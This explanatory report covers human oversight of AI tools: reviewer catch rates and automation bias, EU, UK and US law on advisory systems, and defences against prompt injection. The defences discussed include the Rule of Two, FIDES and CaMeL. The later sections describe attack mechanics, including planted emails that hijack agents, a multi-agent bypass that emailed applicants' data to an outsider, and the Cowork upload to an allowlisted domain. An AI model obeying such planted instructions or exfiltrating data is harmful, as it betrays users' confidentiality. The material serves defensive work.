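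A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026. The facts of this case are also in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. Kahn and colleagues say Maven could give commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

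Until it does, nobody outside can say whether this was automation bias. That depends on what the people approving the strike saw, how long they had and whether anything on their screens conflicted with the target record. If the record was out of date and they checked the target against it, even a slow, careful review would have confirmed the mistake.

### What raises and lowers the catch rate

Expertise and a real stake in the result both help people catch errors in AI output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. This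 is a reason not to apply results from online workers directly to office staff, although the ten breast-screening readers were experts too.

In the emissions experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and showing participants three wrong figures at the start did not help either.

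*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify independently, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. The review also describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

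Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which clinicians became less accurate when an AI was systematically biased, and pictures showing what the AI had based its answer on did not remove the effect. An explanation helps only if it gives the reviewer something to check against the facts. Otherwise it is just more output from the same AI, like the answer Schwartz got when he asked ChatGPT about its own citations.

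Reviewers also need permission to disagree with the AI. In follow-up interviews, the European professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the belief that human operators have the authority to decide as one of several common wrong assumptions about oversight.

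Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when an AI assistant is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate assistant can still be worthwhile. If an upgrade cuts the assistant's error rate from 10% to 2% and the manager's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the share of answers that are wrong after review drops from 4% to 1.4%. But the manager now misses 70% of the assistant's errors instead of 40%, so a catch rate that the company measured before the upgrade no longer applies.

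## How laws treat tools that only advise or that a person checks

Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The tool cannot change the applicant database or write to anyone, and a recruiter approves each rejection, so a security team judging it by read-only access and human review would rate it low-risk.

None of the main laws on such tools bases its rules on whether access is read-only. All of them take human involvement into account, but its effect differs. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it rates as high-risk. In data protection law, human involvement can exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. In US medical law, software designed for a clinician to check can be exempt from regulation as a medical device.

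### Advisory tools under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as machinery. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

Adding a human reviewer does not change how an Annex III system is classified. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, human involvement cannot alter a system's intended purpose. A provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, therefore cannot exempt the system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

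A merely advisory role can change the class, but only under narrow conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the official online text of the rule, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet one of four conditions:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example that may qualify | What would disqualify it |
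|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Adjusting the tone of a drafted document | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern | Replacing the human assessment without proper human review |
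| Prepares for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files | Recommending an outcome in the case at hand |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, defines material influence as an impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome. The European Commission applies this to a tool for officials who decide on public benefits. If the tool supplies the relevant legal provisions, its work may be preparatory. If it recommends a result for a particular claimant, it plays a decisive role and cannot use that exemption, even though the official makes the final decision. This test fits the evidence on wrong advice better than asking whether a tool can act.

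The exemption for searching is harder to defend. Recital 53 assumes that such preparatory tasks have very little effect on the later assessment, but a search that misses three complaints about late deliveries can change a decision about a supplier. The Commission partly addresses this problem in an example about visa files, where software that sorts the documents can be exempt only if it does not hide any, label them as more or less useful, or rank them by an evaluation of their content. An assistant that picks four documents out of 20 to answer a question would probably not meet that condition.

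None of the four exemptions covers a tool that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, reliability or health. For example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions might qualify for the third exemption, but it stays high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

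The Commission also treats connected agents as one system. A component that would be exempt by itself loses the exemption if the agents' combined output materially influences a decision in a listed area. This is sensible because agents with separately limited permissions can still do harm together.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, so a buyer who is told that a tool is "only preparatory" is initially relying on the provider's judgement, as with a read-only hint. But the provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give authorities the documentation on request.

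The office assistant's search for a contract end date falls outside Annex III. That doesn't make the assistant secure, because Annex III lists uses that affect people's health, safety and rights, not ways a tool can leak a company's data.

### Oversight as a duty

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

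The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the European professionals who were warned about a discriminatory AI still let it affect their choices. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not require anyone to measure that share. However, a regulator could argue that people are not overseeing a system "effectively" if they miss most of its errors.

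The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, both reviewers may find the same pair of faces hard to compare.

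These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for systems tied to regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons.

Systems that reach the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private employer that starts using a ranking tool in mid-2027 could use it for years without the protection of Article 14, provided the vendor doesn't significantly change its design.

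### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The GDPR allows such decisions only where they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

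In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited when a human signature is enough to keep a decision from meeting the second condition. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the score to a bank, which decides whether to lend.

The Court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score on which the recipient "draws strongly", even though SCHUFA could be seen as only preparing the bank's decision. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that there would otherwise be a risk of circumventing Article 22. The agency could say that it had made no decision, while the bank could say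 that its decision was not automated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union described such scoring as "prohibited in principle" in its press release. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the affected person does not have to object first. The ruling also extends Article 22 to companies that only supply scores.

The Court did not have to decide how often a recipient must follow a score before the score counts as the decision, because the referring court had said that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Scores with less influence are harder to classify. In the European hiring experiment, the discriminatory AI changed who the professionals chose, but they overrode it so often that its scores would probably not count as decisions under the SCHUFA ruling, though discrimination law could still apply.

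The GDPR may also change. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reported in July 2026 that a separate package of GDPR amendments was awaiting final approval.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision rests solely on automated processing "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which makes explicit that a token signature does not count. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, according to *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules*.

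The consequences of having no meaningful reviewer are milder in the UK than in the EU. The new UK rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026 according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, give organisations more legal grounds for making significant decisions without human involvement. The National Law Review notes that stricter rules remain for special categories of data, which include health and ethnicity.

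The meaning of "meaningful" is still developing. The UK data protection regulator published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), let ministers specify cases that do or do not count. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, interprets the requirement as review that is timely, competent and more than token.

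LOTI also distinguishes two legal roles of human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law can also require it in its own right. People subject to a significant, solely automated decision have rights to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the outcome. Those particular rights do not apply if a reviewer's involvement is meaningful, even if the reviewer catches few errors. A wrongly rejected applicant could therefore have fewer guaranteed ways to object than if the rejection had been fully automated. LOTI points out that other duties, including some that apply only to public bodies, often still require review and transparency.

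### Medical software that a clinician can check

US medical law comes closest to treating human review as a reason for less regulation. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

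1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

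Software that qualifies does not need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. Having a doctor at the end of the process is not enough to meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient information.

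The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

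The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA considers such a recommendation a directive, which would normally fail the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. However, a clinician may need to work through the case independently to know that no other option is appropriate.

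The first criterion keeps mammography software regulated however carefully a radiologist checks it. That is reassuring, given how many of the cancers missed by the AI were also missed by the screening readers. The fourth criterion is weaker because it concerns what the software is intended to let a clinician do, and makers do not have to show that clinicians catch its mistakes. The dermatology physicians could open the sources their assistant cited, but those citations sometimes made a wrong answer more convincing.

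### The applicant-ranking tool under each rule

How the law treats the employer's ranking tool depends partly on whether the recruiter reads every application and uses the ranking as one consideration among several, or approves 400 rejections at nine seconds each.

| Rule | Recruiter reads each application | Recruiter approves the ranking in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
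| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably does not apply, unless a low rank nearly always means rejection | Probably applies, so the practice is prohibited unless an exception covers it |
| UK 2025 Act | Probably meaningful involvement, so the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply | Probably no meaningful involvement, so the practice may be lawful but needs safeguards |
| US exemption for decision support | Does not apply, because the tool has no medical purpose | Does not apply, for the same reason |

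The AI Act row is the most certain, because the Commission's draft describes almost the same product. In its example, recruiters can override the rankings, but the system is high-risk because they use the rankings as a primary input. Scoring people's suitability for a job also normally counts as profiling, which would rule out the exemptions. A tool that only converted applications into a common format might qualify for an exemption. Once the high-risk duties begin, the recruiter's sign-off could help the employer comply with the Act, but the tool would still be high-risk.

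How the GDPR applies depends on evidence the employer may not have collected. If a vendor produces the ranking and a low rank almost always leads to rejection, the vendor's position resembles SCHUFA's. If the employer runs the tool itself, a court would look more directly at whether the recruiter took part in the decision. In both cases, the time spent on each application and the number of reversals would be better evidence than a written policy that a recruiter decides.

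The same records would help in the UK, where the employer must also consider the role of profiling. The employer would find it harder to show that the recruiter's involvement was meaningful if the tool ranked candidates by inferred reliability or personality than if it only checked for a required licence.

### Whether oversight rules protect people or shift blame

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green surveyed 40 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. People cannot do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make faulty tools look legitimate and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for harm to the people overseeing the tools.

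In the hiring example, the vendor could tell a rejected applicant that its tool only advises, and the employer could say that the recruiter made the decision. The recruiter had nine seconds, did not choose the tool and may not know how it works. Requiring "meaningful" human involvement does not fully address Green's concern. In a co-written article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green warned against presenting even meaningful involvement as "an antidote to algorithmic harms". Green wants public agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

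The evidence on catch rates largely supports the first flaw, although some specialists review well. The AI Act partly avoids the second flaw because adding a reviewer does not lower a system's risk class. The second flaw applies more to the GDPR and the UK Act, because under them an employer gains a legal advantage by presenting its recruiter as the real decision-maker.

A human decision-maker can be worth keeping even if they catch few of the tool's errors, because a rejected applicant can ask a named recruiter for reasons and supply facts that neither the tool nor the recruiter had. Suppose 20 of the 400 rejections are wrong and the recruiter catches three, a catch rate of 15%. If six of the other 17 applicants complain and a second person reverses four of those rejections, the number of corrected errors rises from three to seven.

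Someone also has to answer for the decision afterwards. After the police report that included an invented football match, Parliament could question the chief constable, and the police watchdog could investigate individuals. The case illustrates Green's concern, because those under investigation include a staff member who allegedly took information from AI searches, although responsibility for checking the report extended well beyond that person.

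Naming a recruiter as the decision-maker provides accountability, rather than just someone to blame, only if the recruiter can see why an applicant ranked low and has the authority to reinstate them. Applicants also need to know that they can object. Many rejected applicants never learn that a tool ranked them or have reason to suspect a mistake, so appeals will miss many errors too.

Even a working appeal justifies only keeping the recruiter and not rating the tool as low-risk, because an appeal begins after the harm is done. An employer can sometimes reinstate an applicant, but it cannot retrieve a confidential contract that an assistant has already sent to an outsider.

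## Limits on data flow and reviews that can be measured

To prevent such a leak, a company has to limit in advance where data can go, because it can't count on recognising an attacker's text when the assistant reads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a planted email that reads like ordinary correspondence about a restructuring and worked in half of the tests. Filters that sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss such emails, because spotting them is about as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI advises assuming that some manipulation will succeed and limiting the damage, much as a shop caps the refunds that one customer service employee can grant.

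Human review needs a similar change. A company can decide how much to rely on its reviewers if it knows what share of problems they catch, but not if it knows only that a person checks everything.

### The Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta implies a simple rule: no agent should have private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design test. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

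- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

"State" means whatever a system stores, such as files, bookings or account balances. The trifecta concerns only data theft, while Meta's Rule of Two also covers damage. For example, an agent that reads web pages and can delete customer records, but cannot contact anyone, passes the trifecta test and fails the Rule of Two. A truly read-only tool cannot change state, but this removes only half of property C, one of the rule's three properties. The other half is outside communication, so the two tests nearly coincide for such a tool.

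Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant may read the web and a customer's personal details (AB) if a person confirms every booking and the agent never opens a web address it composed itself. A research assistant may browse freely and fill in forms (AC) if its browser holds no saved logins. A coding agent may change live systems (BC) if it reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also switch pairs during a session. It might browse the web first and then open internal files, provided it permanently loses its outside connection in between.

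The rule makes an exception for an agent that needs all three properties, which may still run under human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. If users refuse dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did, at 13.6%, the exception removes most of the rule's protection.

The rule applies to each session, but an assistant with a memory can save a planted note in one session and load it in a later one that never opens an outside page. A company applying the rule should therefore treat saved memories as untrustworthy input. It should also treat agents that pass text to each other as one agent, since separate permissions did not stop such agents from leaking data together.

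### Tracking what a session has read

The Rule of Two sets an agent's limits in advance, whether or not the agent ever reads a suspicious page. Software can instead track what each session has read and tighten the limits only when necessary, which security engineers call information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft version called FIDES. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its agent-building toolkit as an experimental feature, as explained in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026).

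Every piece of text gets two labels, one for trusted or untrusted and one for public or private. When an agent combines texts, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Labels can also list who may read the text. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Suppose the office assistant had such tracking when it met the supplier's page with the planted line:

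1. The manager asks when the supply contract ends. The question counts as trusted.
2. The assistant opens the supplier's page. The software labels the text untrusted, and the whole session now counts as untrusted.
3. The model obeys the planted line and opens the contract. The software allows this, but the session now also counts as private.
4. The model tries to open an address on the attacker's site with the end date added to it. The browser tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the request or asks the manager to approve it.

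The data stayed inside even though the attack worked completely on the model at step 3, and no part of the system had to recognise the attack. Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe a similar use for a possible new label on tools that return untrusted data. After a tool with this label has run, the application could require more approvals for the rest of the session.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded again, so a company gains little from labelling its data unless it also sets rules for what each tool may accept.

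The main drawback comes from how language models mix their inputs. Nobody can yet tell which inputs affected a given sentence in a model's output, so the software has to assume that all of them did. Everything ends up with every label, and the labels stop being useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this "label explosion". An office assistant would reach that point quickly, because almost any mailbox search returns both private mail and a message from an outsider.

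FIDES can delay this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. The software stores the text under a reference, and a second model with no tools answers narrow questions about it. The main model can then pass the supplier's email along without reading it.

In Microsoft's release, a data source that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which removes the protection without warning. Microsoft also suggests skipping the system when an agent has no privileged tools, since the worst case is then "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". This advice is sound only if the developer counts a web browser as privileged. A developer who counts only tools that write would leave the office assistant unprotected.

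### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which works like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request, but no emails or web pages, and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
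3. Where a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as finding an end date in an email, the program hands the text to a second model that has no tools. The software stores the reply without showing it to the planning model.
4. Each stored value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the software checks these records against the company's policies.

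A planted line cannot add a step, because the program was finished before any model read the line, but it can still change a value. If a supplier's email gives a false end date, the second model may extract it, and CaMeL will deliver the false date as planned.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL lets almost no attacks through on AgentDojo and still completes many tasks. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful instructions in the outside text, such as a checkout page that says to log in first. On these tasks, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks with any of four models. GPT-4o without any defence completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded. With the same model, a more flexible defence called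 DRIFT completed 30% of the tasks and let through 0.8% of attacks.

The score of zero reflects the test as well as the defence, because every task required the agent to let text it read decide what to do, which CaMeL rules out. Real office work includes some tasks like this, such as "do whatever the supplier's last email asks for", but also tasks an assistant can plan in advance, such as "find the end date of the supply contract". A company considering this design should first estimate what share of its requests can't be planned in advance. Losing some of those requests may be acceptable, since they also let an outsider's text decide what the agent does.

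Isolation can be less rigid. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has a separate worker process each tool result and return only values in a fixed format. This alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%, with no loss of ordinary performance. Wen and colleagues also found that, in tasks with four tool calls, an undefended agent obeyed a planted instruction 60.5% of the time if it arrived with the first result, but 15.4% of the time if it arrived with the second. An early instruction stays in the model's context at every later step, which is a reason to keep sessions short even without special software.

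Researchers have since extended CaMeL in several directions and found gaps:

- **Checking the plan first.** Nikolaou and colleagues test the finished program against rules about the order of events, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". If the program breaks a rule, the planner can repair it before any tool runs.
- **Operating a computer screen.** Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner prepare in advance for whatever might appear on screen. The average plan grew from 52 lines of code to 213, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could still lead the agent to an attacker's site, because closing cookie notices was part of the plan.
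- **Several agents.** Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that the guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. The first agent put a summary containing a planted instruction into its request, and the second treated the whole request as coming from its user. It then emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues closed that gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The benchmark used general attacks, so the small difference between the last two rates may understate the benefit against an attacker who knows about the gap and targets it.

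Such systems also get less ordinary work done. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that strict flow policies have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% when nobody is available to approve exceptions.

### Permitted sites that accept anyone's data

A list of permitted sites is much easier to adopt than tracking, and many companies already have one in their network equipment. But such a list did not stop the January 2026 attack on Claude Cowork, in which planted text led the agent to use the attacker's access key to upload files to Anthropic's own domain, which was permitted.

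The list worked as configured, but a domain name identifies who runs a server, not whose account receives the data. The same weakness affects any permitted service where strangers can open an account, such as file storage, online forms or code hosting. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that in closed-off environments that allow email, a planted instruction can still put sensitive data in a plausible message.

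No one needed to approve the upload either, according to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. PromptArmor published the attack two days after Cowork's release. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged his report but not fixed the flaw. Anthropic responded to the Cowork disclosure by preparing updates to the environment the agent runs in, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

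A security team should therefore ask, for each entry on its list, whether an outsider could receive or store data there. If so, the team can remove the entry, allow only particular pages, or route the traffic through a gateway that replaces any access key with the company's own. The gateway would have sent Cowork's upload to the company's account instead of the attacker's. But it has to parse each service's requests, so somebody must update it when a service changes.

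### Asking people for fewer decisions

Tracking can also make human review more useful, because the software needs approval only for actions that break a policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that different agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals. Adding label checks reduced the number to 32, and FIDES needed 19 while completing a similar share of the tasks.

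Their own agent can also ask for broader approval. If a trusted colleague emails a ten-item to-do list, the agent could ask the user to approve each action or to endorse the email once. Endorsement changes the email's label to trusted, and the agent can then complete the list without asking again.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, so the results show how many prompts were removed but not whether people would read the remaining ones more carefully. In Yan's study of a simulated assistant, people who saw fewer prompts did not read them more carefully. Claude Code's users may reject plans more often than single requests only because a plan contains more to object to.

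One large decision is also riskier than ten small ones. A user who endorses an email without noticing a planted line has approved whatever the model does because of that line. The approval prompt should therefore show the email as the model receives it, including any text that a mail program would hide.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes work on another approach, which trains a model to predict the user's answers so that the agent asks less often. This is less promising because, where users approve 97% of requests and leave many of them unread, the model would learn from approvals that often involved no real decision.

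### Judging first and seeing the source

Reviewers of answers and drafts can form their own view before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the dermatology physicians in the CORA experiment all answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

Making a judgment before consulting the assistant uses up nearly all the time the assistant was supposed to save, so it suits only a few important decisions. For example, before asking whether to renew the supply contract, the manager could write down a preliminary answer and the main reason for it. The company would then also have a record of how often the assistant changes people's minds, and in which direction.

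Reviewers can check a claim much faster when its source appears beside it. According to research that Liu and Gao cite, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking a contract date is easy in this sense if the screen shows the clause it came from. The software should copy the clause directly from the contract, because a quotation written by the model could contain the same mistake as the answer.

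As in the CORA experiment, though, a source can make a wrong answer more convincing. A genuine clause can support a wrong date if a later amendment replaced it. For contracts, the display should therefore list every amendment on file, including those the assistant did not use.

### Planting known errors

A company can measure its catch rate by adding errors that it already knows about, as Anthropic did in its study of approval prompts. An office could do it as follows:

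1. Someone who knows the work takes correct outputs and introduces realistic errors, such as a date from an expired contract or a summary that leaves out a complaint.
2. The software mixes them into the reviewers' normal work at random times. Reviewers know that tests occur, but not when.
3. The software records whether the reviewer objects, and withdraws the planted output before anyone acts on it.
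4. The company also checks a sample of the outputs that reviewers rejected, to see how many were correct.

If reviewers catch a share *c* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 60%, the margin is about 10 percentage points. With 10 planted errors and the same catch rate, it is about 30 points, too wide to guide most decisions.

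The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. People catch typos far more often than errors they can spot only by knowing a rule, so a company that plants only typos will greatly overestimate its protection. It should report a separate catch rate for each type of error and include omissions, even though they are the hardest to write. Planting errors can also change the catch rate, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and planting makes them more common. That may improve review, but the measured rate may then hold only as long as the tests continue.

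A company can use the same tests to set a limit on each reviewer's workload. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, though fatigue may not be the only reason. A company that plants errors at random points in the working day can see when its own reviewers start missing more of them, and set the limit below that point. Enforcing the limit means hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer outputs.

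### When the reviewer is a model

Companies may hope to avoid that expense by having a second model review instead. Anthropic's automatic check did far better than people on obviously dangerous commands. But a model can also rely too much on the tools that supply its evidence.

Liu and Gao gave 11 model configurations pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, along with notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. When the models were wrongly told that a missing safety check was present, they accepted the claim, and the share of real flaws they found fell by as much as 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and often found it.

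Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. One model regained 12 points of accuracy when it verified each note separately and was then shown which notes had failed. Another gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

The study covers only short pieces of code, but an office could face the same problem. For example, a search tool might report "no later amendments found" because it searched the wrong folder. A reviewing model that accepts this report will approve the wrong contract date, and a person might too. Messages that report no problems therefore need their own check, and planted errors can show whether a reviewing model does that check.

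### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a company's AI tools produce 10,000 outputs a month, and 100 of them (1%) are seriously wrong. The figures in this example are invented, though the lower catch rate is close to the one in Anthropic's study.

| Arrangement | Outputs reviewed | Serious errors caught | Serious errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 14% | 10,000 | 14 | 86 |
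| Reviewers catch 60% | 10,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Reviewers catch 60%, but see only the riskiest fifth, which contains 70 of the errors | 2,000 | 42 | 58 |
| Reviewers catch 14%, and a better tool makes half as many errors | 10,000 | 7 | 43 |

The third arrangement lets through far fewer errors than the first while reviewing a fifth as many outputs. But it depends on the company being able to predict where serious errors occur, and nobody reviews the other 8,000 outputs, which contain 30 errors. The fourth does almost as well as the second without better review, so a company should compare the price of a better tool with the price of better reviewers.

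The second arrangement is rare because it takes so much time. At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews a month take 500 hours, which is full-time work for three or four people. At 30 seconds each, one person could finish them in 83 hours but would rarely have time to open a contract.

Reviewers also reject good work. If they wrongly reject 1% of the 9,900 outputs without serious errors, that is 99 false rejections, more than the number of errors they catch in any of these arrangements. Review may still be worthwhile if redoing an answer takes ten minutes and a missed notice period costs a year's payments.

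Even the best arrangement lets through 40 serious errors a month. Whether the company can accept that depends on how much damage one error can do, which the phrase "a person checks everything" doesn't cover.

### What to remove from the office assistant

The data-flow test starts with a list of everything the assistant can reach:

| Part | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
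| Mail search | Yes | Yes | No | Keep, with permission to read only |
| Document search | Yes | Sometimes | No | Keep |
| Contract connector | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if its maker hosts it | Run it on the company's own server, with a read-only database account |
| Web browser | No | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| Images and link previews in answers | No | No | Yes | Block |
| Memory | Yes | Yes, if it saves planted text | No | Switch off |

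Mail search alone gives the assistant two of the three dangerous properties, access to private data and exposure to text from outsiders, and the company can't easily remove either. The assistant can't do its job without private mail. Restricting it to mail from colleagues would hide the suppliers' messages that the manager asks about, and would still let in outside text that colleagues forward. The company therefore has to block every way the assistant could send data out, because an attacker needs only one.

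The browser is the largest loss. The manager can still do web research in a second assistant that has no access to company data, which is Meta's AC pair. Copying an answer from there into the first assistant may bring in a planted instruction, but the first assistant cannot send anything out. The manager must keep confidential details out of questions to the second assistant. Alternatively, the office assistant could read stored copies of web pages, as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI warns that search results may then be limited, unavailable or out of date, which matters for questions about a supplier's current prices.

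An administrator also needs to block the Microsoft 365 write tools before Anthropic turns them on by default on 9 December. Otherwise the assistant will be able to send email, with an approval prompt as the main barrier. Afterwards, the security team should test whether the assistant can reach a server the company controls, and check that neither a page request nor a domain-name lookup arrives.

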